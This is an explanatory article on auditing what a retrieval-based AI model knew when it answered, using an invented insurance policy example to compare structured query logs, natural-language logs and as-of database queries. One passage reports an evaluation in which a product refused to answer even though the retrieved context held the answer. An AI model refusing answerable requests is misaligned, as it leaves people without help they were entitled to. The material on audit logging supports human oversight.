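# Verifying What an AI System Knew: Structured Query Logs and Natural-Language Logs of Retrieval

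## What the two kinds of log record

Many AI systems look up information before they answer, such as a customer's file, a page of company rules or a set of search results, and base their reply on it. When somebody later disputes the reply, an auditor has to work out what the system knew at the time. The main evidence is usually the log, the record that the system's software wrote as it ran. Structured query logs and natural-language logs support different conclusions about the same event. A structured query log holds the exact query, its parameters and its result in fixed fields that another program can read, while a natural-language log holds a request and a reply as ordinary text, which a reader has to interpret.

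### How retrieval works

A language model learns from a large body of text until its training stops. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's knowledge from then on as frozen in its parameters, the numbers set by training, and notes that it may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. That knowledge will not include a client's files or yesterday's news. Retrieval fills the gap by fetching data from a store outside the model for the model to use in an answer.

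Usually, a user asks a question, and software or the model itself turns it into a query. A store, which may be a database, a collection of documents or a search engine, returns whatever matches. Software puts the returned data into the context, which is the text given to the model, and the model writes its answer from that context.

Information can change or drop out at each of these steps. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when the system searches, while in an agent, the model decides as it runs whether to search, what to search for and how often. In both cases, the query may differ greatly from the question. In one technique that Tang and colleagues describe, a model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that text, on the theory that documents resemble answers more than they resemble questions.

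Stores also differ in how they find matches. A database query normally contains predicates, which are conditions a record must meet to be returned, such as "the policy number equals P-118". Vector search turns the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's, so it can return something even when nothing in the store answers the question.

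The store returns only a set of candidates. Many systems rerank them, drop the weaker ones, and trim or summarize the rest before passing them to the model. A store can therefore return a fact that the model never receives.

### An invented example: policy P-118

In an invented example, a customer asks an insurer's assistant on 3 March 2026 what policy P-118 covers. The insurer's database has one row for each risk that a policy covers, and the rows for P-118 end up as follows.

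| Row | Cover | Effective from | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-1 | Fire | 1 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 |
| C-2 | Theft | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2026 |
| C-3 | Flood | 1 March 2026 | 4 March 2026 |

The assistant answers "fire and theft". Flood cover had been in force for two days by then, but nobody entered it until the day after the conversation, so row C-3 did not exist when the assistant looked.

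The two date columns separate valid time, when a fact held in the world, from recorded time, when it entered the store. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a paper on agent software design, uses both to define a system's belief state at a past moment. The belief state at (*t*<sub>v</sub>, *t*<sub>r</sub>) is the set of facts whose valid interval contains *t*<sub>v</sub> and whose record interval contains *t*<sub>r</sub>. For P-118, the state at (3 March, 3 March) is fire and theft, and the state at (3 March, 4 March) also includes flood. The assistant reported the store's contents correctly but omitted the policy's flood cover.

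An auditor who opens the database a week later sees three rows, all effective by 3 March. Without the recorded dates, the auditor would naturally conclude that the assistant missed one. More generally, Banu points out that with a single time axis, nobody can tell whether, after the decision, the world changed or somebody corrected the record, although an audit should treat the two very differently. This is why as-of queries, which run against the data as the store held it at a stated past moment, rely on the recorded dates.

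Here is the retrieval as a structured query log might hold it.

```
{
  "time": "2026-03-03T10:15:02Z",
  "query": "SELECT row_id, cover, effective_from
            FROM policy_cover
            WHERE policy_id = ? AND effective_from <= ?",
  "parameters": ["P-118", "2026-03-03"],
  "result": [
    {"row_id": "C-1", "cover": "fire",
     "effective_from": "2026-01-01"},
    {"row_id": "C-2", "cover": "theft",
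     "effective_from": "2026-02-01"}
  ]
}
```

The query is in SQL, the standard language for databases. The words after SELECT name the returned fields, the values the query returns for each matching record. The words after WHERE are the predicates, and the parameters fill in the question marks. With this query, the software requested every cover on P-118 that had taken effect by 3 March.

The natural-language entry for the same event gives the time as 10:15 on 3 March 2026. It records the request as "What does policy P-118 cover?" and the reply as "Policy P-118 covers fire and theft."

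### What an auditor can read and what remains to infer

The structured entry shows that the software searched for policy P-118, filtered on the effective date, and received rows C-1 and C-2 but no row for flood. The returned fields did not include the recorded date, so the model could not have learned from this result how fresh the data was.

The entry leaves out the conversation. An auditor cannot tell from it what the customer asked or what the assistant replied, and has to infer that both rows reached the model. The entry also doesn't show why the flood row is missing. The row may not have existed yet, or it may have had a wrong effective date, say 1 May, that failed the date predicate and that somebody later fixed. Only the store's history can show which happened, and each would be a different person's mistake.

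The natural-language entry, by contrast, preserves the exact words that the customer read, which are often what the dispute is about, but nearly everything about the retrieval has to be inferred. The reply is consistent with a query that returned two rows, a query that returned three rows followed by a summary that omitted one, a query with the wrong date, or no query at all. "Third party, fire and theft" is a standard level of motor insurance in Britain, so a model that had looked nothing up could have produced "fire and theft" just because those words often follow "third party".

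Even if the assistant had written "According to our policy database, P-118 covers fire and theft", the entry would show only that the assistant mentioned a database. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, a forensic study of agent logs: a log of tool calls can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, while an accompanying explanation records only what the agent said.

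### Five senses of "the system knew"

Suppose the customer, believing P-118 had no flood cover, bought a second policy that afternoon and now wants the money back. The insurer replies that its system did not know about the flood cover. This reply could mean at least five things, and the logs provide more evidence about some of these than others.

It may mean that the fact was not in the store. The fact about flood cover was missing on 3 March but was there a day later.

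The store may have held the fact but not returned it, because the query named the wrong policy or a predicate excluded the row.

A third reading is that the fact was not in the model's context, the text it had as input. This reading comes closest to a formal definition of knowledge that Banu takes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. Let obs(*s*) be what an agent observes when the whole system is in state *s*, after any filtering of its inputs. The agent knows a proposition φ in state *s* if and only if φ is true in every state *s*′ for which obs(*s*′) = obs(*s*). On this definition, an agent knows exactly what its observations guarantee, regardless of what it does with those observations.

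In the P-118 case, suppose that every row in the database is accurate, though new rows may arrive late, and that both returned rows reached the model. By this definition, the assistant knew that P-118 covered fire and theft, since every state consistent with those rows has both covers in force. It did not know that the list was complete, because rows C-1 and C-2 would look the same if the customer also had flood cover that nobody had entered yet. But most customers would take "fire and theft" to be the whole list, so the answer conveyed more than the assistant knew.

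The fact may also have been in the context without influencing the answer. In the pilot runs of *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of retrieval systems, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved context contained the answer. Conversely, if a model receives ten passages and cites two, the other eight may still have influenced its answer, as *ProvenAI* (2026), a paper on tracing evidence in generated answers, points out.

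Last, the system may have known the fact from training. A model can answer from what it learned in training without searching, but it cannot attribute such an answer to a particular document in its training data, as *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes. The training data is unlikely to include a private policy, but it probably includes general knowledge about insurance, which is enough to produce a plausible guess about P-118.

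The table sets out what each kind of log can address in principle, if its keepers have kept it whole.

| Sense | Structured query log | Natural-language log |
|---|---|---|
| In the store | Yes for rows it returned; for missing rows, only with the store's history | No |
| Returned | Yes | Only if the text includes the result |
| In the context | Only if a further field holds the text sent to the model | Only if the text is the model's full input |
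| Influenced the answer | No, though it can supply material for a test | No, though it can supply material for a test |
| Trained in | No | No |

In any one retrieval, a fact must be stored before the query can return it, and returned before it can enter the context. An auditor who can show that the store had no flood row on 3 March therefore does not need to check whether the query returned it. This rules out only that retrieval as a source of the fact. If the customer had written "I added flood cover on Sunday" earlier in the conversation, the fact would have been in the context without being retrieved from the database.

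Influence is harder to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, sorts recorded relations by their origin. It calls them instrumented if the running software emits them, inferred if a person or a model adds them by later judgement, and declared if the agent reports them about itself. Declared relations, such as generated citations, are the weakest. In the P-118 case, the return of row C-1 is instrumented, and a phrase such as "according to our policy database" is declared. The claim that row C-1 shaped the answer is always an inference, and it needs a test such as removing the row and running the model again.

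Trained-in knowledge complicates such tests because a model can answer correctly without using the evidence. Tang and colleagues credit retrieval only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. A citation does not meet that standard, since the model may have attached a source to an answer it could have produced from training.

### Logs between the two ends

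The two P-118 entries are extremes, and most real logs fall between them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. The framework that writes the log sets a fixed structure, which records details such as which step belongs to which and which model ran. Within that structure, the user's questions, the retrieved context and the model's messages are largely free text.

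File format is therefore a poor guide to what a log can establish. Datasette's *Logging to SQLite*, the manual for a command-line tool that saves prompts and responses, includes a sample record in JSON, a common machine-readable format. The record has fields for the prompt ("hi"), the response (a greeting), the model's name, the time, the duration (560 milliseconds) and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A program can sort thousands of such records by date or by model, but if the prompt had been about P-118, no field would have held a query or a row.

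Transcripts, by contrast, can contain more than their form suggests. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common field names for software logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* illustrates the field for a model's input with a short conversation about the weather in Paris. Along with ordinary text, the conversation includes the exact call to a weather tool, with the location as a named argument, and the tool's result, the phrase "rainy, 57°F". Elsewhere, the document shows a tool result split into named fields for high temperature, low temperature and conditions. An auditor could use a program to compare the values in those fields, but would have to parse the phrase first.

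OpenTelemetry also defines a record for retrieval, which falls in the middle of the range. One field holds the query text, such as "weather in Paris", and another holds the documents returned, each with at least an identifier and a relevance score. For P-118, the record might show the customer's question as the query and C-1 and C-2 as the results, with no predicates or cover names. Both fields are optional, so a developer who keeps the defaults gets a record that a retrieval happened, perhaps with the name of the data source, but little that would help an auditor with a question about flood cover.

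A reader can miss the exact calls even when they are in the log. The tool that Datasette documents can store tool calls and their results as separate, typed parts of a message, but its text search covers only what the user typed and what the model wrote. An auditor who searched the log for the row identifier "C-1" would find nothing if it appeared only in a tool result.

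## Choosing the fields of a query record

The designer of a query log must choose its fields before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. The short P-118 entry records only the time, query, parameters and result, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether a permission rule hid the flood row, whether the software cut the result short, or which answer the rows went into. A fuller record of the same retrieval might look like this, with invented identifiers and a shortened hash.

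```
{
  "record_format": "3",
  "retrieval_id": "R-5521",
  "started": "2026-03-03T10:15:02.114Z",
  "finished": "2026-03-03T10:15:02.131Z",
  "user_message": "M-208-3",
  "model_call": "G-208-4",
  "caller": {"service": "customer-assistant",
             "acting_for": "customer K-204"},
  "data_version": {"server": "replica-2",
                   "last_transaction": 88213},
  "query": "SELECT row_id, cover, effective_from
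            FROM policy_cover
            WHERE policy_id = ? AND effective_from <= ?",
  "parameters": ["P-118", "2026-03-03"],
  "predicates": [
    {"field": "policy_id", "test": "=",
     "value": "P-118", "set_by": "query"},
    {"field": "effective_from", "test": "<=",
     "value": "2026-03-03", "set_by": "query"},
    {"field": "policy_id", "test": "in",
     "value": ["P-118", "P-140"],
     "set_by": "permission rule"}
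  ],
  "requested_fields": ["row_id", "cover", "effective_from"],
  "returned_fields": ["row_id", "cover", "effective_from"],
  "row_limit": 100,
  "row_count": 2,
  "result_truncated": false,
  "log_truncated": false,
  "error": null,
  "result": [
    {"row_id": "C-1", "cover": "fire",
     "effective_from": "2026-01-01"},
    {"row_id": "C-2", "cover": "theft",
     "effective_from": "2026-02-01"}
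  ],
  "row_versions": {"C-1": 1, "C-2": 1},
  "result_hash": "sha256:7c1e..."
}
```

### The question behind each field

An auditor usually starts with the query the software sent. Filling in the parameters gives the conditions the database applied: `policy_id = 'P-118' AND effective_from <= '2026-03-03'`. The record has to contain the values the database used. If a developer had written the date condition as `effective_from <= CURRENT_DATE`, the query text would be the same every day, and around midnight the date would depend on the server's time zone. The record would then need the date the server computed.

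The list of predicates records the conditions that could have kept a row out of the result. Some repeat the query in a form that a program can search, for instance to find every lookup that had no date condition. Others are not in the query text, such as the database's rule here that limits the assistant to the policies customer K-204 holds (P-118 and P-140). An auditor who read only the SQL would not see that rule. The caller field records on whose behalf the query ran. Many assistants connect to a database through one shared account, so the database's own log may show the same user for every customer.

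The requested and returned fields together show what the model could have learned from a row. They differ when a database masks a column by sending blanks to callers who aren't allowed to see the real values. An auditor with only the list of requested fields would assume that the model had those values.

Row identifiers show which rows the query returned, and row versions show what those rows contained at the time. Suppose an employee later corrects the start date of theft cover. The row keeps the identifier C-2, but its version changes from 1 to 2, and the insurer can search for every answer that relied on version 1. The logging software has to fetch these version numbers from the store, but it does not have to pass them to the model.

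The count, limit and error fields help show whether the software got everything that matched. The count of two is well below the limit of 100, so the limit removed nothing. The error field shows whether the query finished, which matters because programs sometimes catch a timeout and give the model an empty list. A separate flag shows whether the logging tool truncated the record, since these tools often shorten long values. OpenTelemetry, for example, lets them truncate the messages they record, so a model may have received more than its log contains.

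The data version identifies the state of the store the query ran against. Many databases spread reads over replicas, copies that can lag behind the main one, so the record gives both the server and the last transaction it had applied. If the flood row arrived in transaction 88590, a query to a server that had applied nothing after 88213 could not have returned it. The number is useful only while someone can still look up that state of the data.

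A result hash is a short fingerprint computed from the returned rows. An auditor can use it to check that a saved copy of the result matches what the software received. This check is reliable only if the designer has fixed the row order and value format, because the same result could otherwise produce different hashes. Anyone able to edit the entry could also recompute its hash, which is why tamper-evident logs chain the hashes of successive entries.

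Finally, the record links the retrieval to the customer's message and to the model call that was due to receive the rows. The link to the model call doesn't prove that the rows arrived, since software may have trimmed them on the way. To confirm that they did, the auditor has to open the entry for the model call and find the rows in the saved input. If the answer cites its sources by label, that entry must also map each label to a row identifier.

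### Coverage, fidelity and undecidable rules

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two measures of how well a log records what a system did. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Relevant actions include database queries, tool calls, file operations and approvals, and whoever deploys the system decides which ones count. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log preserves, averaged over the logged actions.

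In symbols, let *S*<sub>rel</sub> be the set of relevant actions and *F*<sub>log</sub>(*s*) the set of fields about action *s* that an auditor can recover from the log. Let *F*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) be the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct what *s* did, and let *S*<sub>cov</sub> be the relevant actions for which *F*<sub>log</sub>(*s*) is not empty. Then

coverage = |*S*<sub>cov</sub>| / |*S*<sub>rel</sub>|

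fidelity = the mean, over all *s* in *S*<sub>cov</sub>, of |*F*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) ∩ *F*<sub>log</sub>(*s*)| / |*F*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*)|

If there were no relevant actions, both measures are 1 by convention. If there were relevant actions but the log has none of them, fidelity is 0.

Suppose the insurer's assistant makes 200 retrievals in a day, and reconstructing each one takes ten fields. Log A has an entry for every retrieval, but each entry holds only the time and the name of the table. Its coverage is 200/200 = 1 and its fidelity is 2/10 = 0.2. Log B has entries for only 150 retrievals, because a developer forgot to add logging to one part of the program, but each entry holds nine of the ten fields. Its coverage is 0.75 and its fidelity is 0.9. The 50 missing retrievals don't lower log B's fidelity, so the two numbers need to be read together. Fidelity also gives every field the same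 weight, although losing the parameters usually makes a retrieval much harder to reconstruct than losing the finishing time.

Developers can easily produce logs like A while following reasonable advice. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide for agent developers, recommends a fixed JSON format whose standard fields are a timestamp, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the operation type, the decision rationale and the outcome. A log with only these seven fields could cover every lookup of P-118 without having a field for the policy number or the rows. Privacy rules can have a similar effect. GitLab's *LLM logging*, the company's instructions to its developers, forbids logging user inputs and complete prompts containing user data without explicit permission. When the setting for expanded logging is off, entries keep only their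 required fields.

A single missing field can do more harm than either measure suggests. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking a rule against a log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable. Let *F*<sub>π</sub> be the fields that rule π requires, and *S*<sub>π</sub> the steps whose recorded fields could help to decide it. They prove that if some field in *F*<sub>π</sub> is missing from every step in *S*<sub>π</sub>, then π is undecidable, because deciding it requires all the fields in *F*<sub>π</sub>.

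Suppose the insurer has a rule that the assistant may read only policies held by the customer it is serving. Checking this requires the policy number and the customer's identity. If log B lacks only the caller field, the rule is undecidable for all 150 logged retrievals, despite a fidelity of 0.9. If four of the insurer's ten rules depend on the customer's identity, at most six are decidable, no matter how many more retrievals are logged in the same way.

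Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, and it is also a little too strict. For example, if a rule requires every query to have both a date predicate and a named customer, a query with no date predicate violates it whoever the customer was. Yet under the proposition, the rule would be undecidable if the log had no customer field. A field missing from one log does not always make a rule undecidable, because the definition counts fields from any entry that describes the step. If log B's entries link to a chat record that identifies the customer, the rule about policyholders becomes decidable. But if a field left no trace anywhere, later analysis cannot recover it.

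Capturing full records need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a layer their group developed, which intercepts each tool call before it runs and saves its name, full arguments, output and time. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay, including checks for dangerous calls, was 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model response takes 1 to 30 seconds. The records also take up storage, which this figure does not measure. Nian and colleagues have not fully audited a deployed system, and they offer no guidance on how high coverage or fidelity should be.

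### What an empty result shows

Suppose the assistant had instead asked the database only for flood cover on P-118 and received zero rows. If the query finished and the log is accurate, the entry shows that this query supplied no flood row, whatever the reason. The insurer would need more evidence to show that it had no record of flood cover, or that the model had not been given the fact some other way.

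If a permission filter applies, zero rows means only that there was no matching row *that this caller was allowed to see*, which doesn't establish that there was no record. The query's own predicates can also miss a row that is in the store. Someone may have entered the cover as "flooding" or left the start date blank. In SQL, a comparison with a blank date is never true, so the condition `effective_from <= '2026-03-03'` silently drops such a row.

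A limit of 100 rows can produce an empty result despite a match if the software applies the limit before the filter. For example, the software might fetch the 100 most recently changed rows and then select those for flood, which returns nothing if the only flood row is number 101. A 100-row limit applied after the filter cannot cause this. Paged results cause a similar problem, since an empty third page doesn't show whether the first two were empty.

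Timeouts can make even the narrow conclusion wrong. Some programs retry after a failure, and the retry may have its own log entry with rows in it. Others use whatever arrived before the timeout, even though the log records only an error and a count of zero. An auditor therefore needs the error field, a record of every attempt, and some assurance that the count matches what the program passed on.

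The fact may also have come from another source, such as an earlier message, a saved result from a previous query, or a second tool. To rule these out, the auditor needs a complete log with every entry linked to the model call, because one unlogged retrieval could have supplied the flood row. The model's full input, if the log has it, is more direct evidence, because the auditor can search it for any mention of flood cover without tracing every way the fact could have arrived. Even then, the model could have guessed the fact from what it learned in training.

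### The equivalent record for vector search

A vector search has few or no predicates, so its record needs other fields. For example, the assistant might also search the insurer's policy booklets to find out what counts as a flood.

```
{
  "query_text": "What counts as flood damage?",
  "embedding_model": "embed-3, revision 2",
  "index": "policy-booklets, build 57",
  "similarity": "cosine",
  "filters": [{"field": "language", "test": "=",
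               "value": "en"}],
  "passages_requested": 5,
  "cut_off": 0.75,
  "returned": [
    {"passage": "W-12/4", "score": 0.83,
     "text_hash": "sha256:b04d..."},
    {"passage": "W-12/9", "score": 0.78,
     "text_hash": "sha256:51fa..."}
  ],
  "rejected": [{"passage": "W-31/2", "score": 0.74}]
}
```

The embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers. Another model, or a revision of the same one, would give different lists, so a score of 0.83 means little without the model's exact name. The index is the searchable collection of those lists. Its build number shows which passages were available and how the software had split the booklets into passages. The fields for the caller, errors and links are the same as for a database query.

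The entry should hold the text of each passage, or at least its hash, because an identifier such as W-12/4 may refer to different words after someone edits the booklet or the software splits it in new places. Saved text lets the auditor read what the system retrieved. A hash can only confirm a copy found elsewhere, so it helps little if nobody kept a copy.

It is harder to draw conclusions from what a vector search did not return. A search without a cut-off returns the nearest passages however poorly they match, so an empty result usually means that a cut-off or filter excluded everything, or that the index was empty. A missing passage may have ranked sixth in a search limited to five results. Many indexes also save time by searching approximately, so they can miss a passage that an exact search would have found. Recording near misses helps a little. For example, the last line of the entry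 shows the auditor that passage W-31/2 missed the cut-off by 0.01.

Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026), in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)*, go further and call vector search opaque, because closeness between lists of numbers explains nothing that a person can verify. This is partly right. An auditor with the full record and the preserved index can recompute every score and confirm why the software kept one passage and dropped another, but cannot say in words why one text scored 0.83 and the other 0.74. With a predicate, the auditor can give the reason in words, for example that the database left out a row because its start date was after 3 March.

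### MOSS, a system that retrieves by explicit SQL

MOSS is the memory system that Lacasse and colleagues built to avoid this problem. It stores records of one scholar's working life, and in June 2026 it held 110,183 summarized segments of conversation and a catalogue of 163,494 files. When the scholar asks a question, a model classifies it and sends a request to a component that translates the request into SQL. The request includes weights for features such as date, topic or mood. The model can also write the SQL itself. The database then runs the query without a language model. The model inspects the rows and may reformulate the request up to fifteen times before it answers.

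Lacasse and colleagues describe MOSS as "auditable by construction". It logs every call as it happens and keeps the original conversations in plain text. They claim that, for any past response, a user or compliance officer can find out what the system retrieved, by which query, with which weights, and why.

They did not measure this. Their evidence comes from about a year of daily use by one person, without a controlled comparison, and they report no audit of whether the logs could explain a set of past answers. Their impression from using the system was that wrong answers were diagnosable, because each one could be traced to a wrong query or a gap in the indexing. That is encouraging, but it is evidence about debugging by people who know the system well, and an outside auditor examining a disputed answer from six months ago has a harder task.

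The same query on the same state of the database returns the same result, and anyone can read the query's conditions. The "why" in the claim is less well supported. Lacasse and colleagues acknowledge that a model still writes the query and that its output varies from run to run, so the log records which weights the model chose but not why it chose them. The database also grows with every conversation, so an old query run today may return new rows unless somebody has kept the earlier state. Most everyday answers come from summaries in the database, without anyone opening the original files. Software generated those summaries, so even a perfect record of the query doesn't establish whether a summary matched the conversation.

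### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

Most developers will use whatever record their logging tools produce instead of designing their own. OpenTelemetry's conventions matter because many tools can share them, and two sets apply to retrieval. One covers generative AI and includes the retrieval entry described earlier. The other, *Semantic conventions for SQL databases client operations*, covers ordinary database queries and has the status "stable".

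| Part of the record | Generative AI retrieval entry | SQL entry |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | Optional | Recorded by default if it uses parameters |
| Parameter values | No field | Optional |
| Returned rows or documents | Optional, at least identifiers and scores | No field |
| Number of results | No field | Optional |
| Error | Required if the operation failed | Required if the operation failed |
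| Data or index version | No field | No field |
| Permission filters | No field | No field |

For P-118, the default SQL entry would contain `WHERE policy_id = ? AND effective_from <= ?`, with question marks in place of the values. An auditor would learn that the assistant looked up somebody's policy, but not whose. Writing the policy number directly into the query would not help. Under the SQL conventions, tools should not collect query text containing such values by default unless they first remove sensitive data, for example by blanking out the values, because these may identify people. Tools should also record the server address from the program's settings, not the address of the server that answered, so an entry may not show that a lagging replica was involved.

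The AI conventions have a separate entry for tool calls, with optional fields for the full arguments and the full result, and they allow tools to add database fields to the description of a data source. A developer who enabled all of these could recover the query, its parameters and the rows for P-118, but would still need custom fields for the data version and the permission rule. Custom fields work well within one company, but Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that such local conventions break down easily between groups. Even if two laboratories keep complete logs, an audit question that works on one laboratory's logs may not work on the other's.

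The AI conventions are also changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, they gained the retrieval entry only in version 1.40, and every release since 1.37 has changed the AI fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of these fields, now marks them all as moved to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry says existing tools should keep producing the version they already use unless a developer opts in to the new one. Two logs from the same month may therefore use different names for the same thing, which is why the P-118 record starts with a format number.

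### Audit queries as an acceptance test

One way to judge a log format is to list the questions an auditor will ask and check whether a program can answer them. Yin and colleagues do this for AI systems that do scientific research. Their queries include tracing a number in a manuscript back to its source table, and they call the list "a useful acceptance test for an implementation". By their standard, a system that logs every prompt and tool call can still fail. A comparable list for the insurer might begin as follows.

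| Audit query | Fields it needs | Answer for P-118 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rows did the software fetch for the answer "fire and theft"? | Model call, row identifiers and versions | C-1 and C-2, both version 1 |
| Could a permission rule have hidden a row? | Caller, predicates | No, the rule allowed all of P-118 |
| Did the query run before the flood row existed? | Data version, with the store's history | Yes, 88213 came before 88590 |
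| Did the assistant read a policy that the customer does not hold? | Caller, parameters, predicates | No |
| Which answers followed a failed or shortened retrieval? | Error, truncation, model call | Not this one |

The list should also include a query about deliberate gaps. Yin and colleagues require that redaction remove access to an event's content but keep the record that the event took place. Otherwise an auditor cannot distinguish a hidden result from one that nobody logged.

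Yin and colleagues also propose trials with independent auditors to compare the new records with the best existing ones. The trials would measure how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims and how much they agree on the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that covers the whole chain from retrieval to answer, and they list a unified format for agent logs as an open problem.

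A designer can run a small test of the log format before launch. In one test conversation, the designer forces the database query to time out, and in another, hides the only matching row behind a permission rule. A colleague who did not build the system then tries to explain both empty results from the log alone. If the two entries look the same, the format lacks a field to distinguish a timeout from a permission restriction.

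## Preserving the data a query ran against

Suppose an auditor opens the P-118 entry on 10 March and reruns the logged query with the same parameters. The database returns fire, theft and flood, although the log has only fire and theft. An employee added the flood row on 4 March, and the condition `effective_from <= '2026-03-03'` doesn't exclude it because the flood cover began on 1 March.

The problem also arises outside insurance. *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (2026), which describes a map-based supply-chain system, notes that the same query can return different answers after a restriction or a hazard layer changes. The auditor therefore needs both the exact query and the data as it stood when the query ran.

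### Valid time and recorded time

The P-118 table gave each cover one date for when it took effect (valid time) and one for when it entered the store (recorded time). *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines recorded time, which it calls transaction time, as the whole period during which a fact is current in the database and a query can retrieve it. Valid time can be a period too.

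People usually supply valid times, which can be in the future, and may correct them later. The database generates recorded times itself. They cannot be in the future, and nobody can change past ones. By this definition, a "recorded on" column that employees can edit does not hold recorded time.

To keep both times, a store holds one or more versions of each row. Each version *r* has a valid period from *v*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) to *v*<sub>2</sub>(*r*) and a recorded period from *r*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) to *r*<sub>2</sub>(*r*). Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, a design for the memory of AI agents, uses the term as-of view for what Banu calls a belief state. For a store *M*, a valid time *t*<sub>v</sub> and a recorded time *t*<sub>r</sub>, it is

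asof(*M*, *t*<sub>v</sub>, *t*<sub>r</sub>) = { *r* in *M* : *v*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) ≤ *t*<sub>v</sub> < *v*<sub>2</sub>(*r*) and *r*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) ≤ *t*<sub>r</sub> < *r*<sub>2</sub>(*r*) }

Each period includes its start but not its end, so if one version replaces another at noon, only the new one is current at noon. When someone corrects a row, the database keeps the old version, ends its recorded period, and adds a new version.

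### Whether the system missed the flood cover

The SQL standard has had a notation for as-of queries since 2011. For P-118, the auditor would write:

```
SELECT row_id, cover, effective_from
FROM policy_cover
  FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF
  TIMESTAMP '2026-03-03 10:15:02.114'
WHERE policy_id = 'P-118'
  AND effective_from <= '2026-03-03'
```

The new clause sets the recorded time, while the date condition still deals with valid time.

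| Query | Data it ran against | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on 3 March | The store at 10:15 on 3 March | C-1, C-2 |
| Same query, on 10 March | The current store | C-1, C-2, C-3 |
| As-of query, on 10 March | The store as recorded at 10:15 on 3 March | C-1, C-2 |

The as-of result matches the log, so the assistant's query returned every matching row the store held at the time. If the as-of query had returned three rows, including the flood row, it would be fair to say that the system missed that row, and the auditor would look for whatever kept it out of the logged result, such as a permission rule or a lagging replica.

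The match leaves one possibility open. An employee may have entered the flood cover on time but with the wrong start date, in which case the history of row C-3 would look like this:

| Version of C-3 | Effective from | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 May 2026 | 1 March 2026 | 4 March 2026 |
| 2 | 1 March 2026 | 4 March 2026 | Still current |

With this history, all three queries in the earlier table return the same rows as before. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor removes the date condition and runs the as-of query again. If nobody had entered the cover by 3 March, the query still returns two rows. If somebody had entered it with the wrong date, the query also returns a third row, which shows flood cover starting on 1 May. The assistant never ran this second query, so the auditor can run it only if the insurer kept the whole earlier state of the table.

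The as-of time must also be precise. If an employee had added the flood row at four in the afternoon on 3 March, a query as of the end of that day would return it and wrongly suggest that the assistant had missed it.

### Ways to keep the earlier state

When nobody has kept earlier versions of the data, investigators have to rebuild them. The OpenClaw agent, for example, stores its memory mainly in plain text files that change as it works. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, suggests recovering old versions of those files from session transcripts to approximate what the agent knew as closely as the evidence allows.

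There are four common ways to avoid such guesswork.

| Method | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Save the returned rows in the log | Storage for every result, with many duplicates | Everything the query did not return |
| Take regular snapshots | A copy of the store each time | Changes between two snapshots |
| Keep every version of each row | Storage for every change, and more complex queries | Anything that changed before versioning began |
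| Use a database with built-in time travel | A suitable product, plus storage for its history | Often the history of anything other than rows |

Saving the returned rows is the simplest method, and the fuller P-118 record already does it. The saved rows remain readable even if the insurer replaces its database. But they cannot show whether the store also contained a flood row with the wrong date, and the auditor has no independent data to check them against.

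A snapshot preserves even the rows that no query returned, but only as they stood at one moment. Suppose the insurer copies its database every midnight. If the flood row is missing from the copy made before the conversation and present in the one made after it, the auditor can't tell whether it arrived before 10:15. A row added at nine and deleted at five would appear in neither copy. A year of full nightly copies of a 50-gigabyte database would take up about 18 terabytes, although many snapshot tools save space by storing unchanged data only once. Snapshots also complicate erasure, since deleting a fact from a live store does not remove it from earlier copies, as Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) point out about their agent memory in *LEDGER*.

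A version history grows with the number of changes instead. If 1% of the same database changed each day, a year of new versions would take roughly 180 gigabytes. The memory system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) keeps such a history. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the software marks the old fact as no longer valid and links the new fact to it. An auditor shouldn't assume that other agents do the same, because the *TOKI* survey of widely used agent memories found that terms for the two kinds of time were largely absent.

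Some databases have built-in version history. The manual for jOOQ, a library for writing database queries, lists DB2, MariaDB, Oracle and SQL Server among the products that support recorded time, valid time or both. With such a product, the insurer doesn't need to write its own versioning code, but its staff still need to check how long the product keeps old versions and which time it records for each change. SQL Server, for example, records the start time of the transaction that wrote the row. If a transaction began at 10:15:01 and finished at 10:15:04, its row would appear in an as-of query for 10:15:02, although the assistant could not have retrieved it then.

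The last transaction number in the P-118 record, 88213, helps to settle such cases, but it may mean nothing if the insurer changes databases. According to SAP's *Working with Temporal Tables*, older history tables in the SAP HANA database identified past states by numbers that could not be moved to another installation. The record therefore needs the time as well.

### An earlier solution from research data

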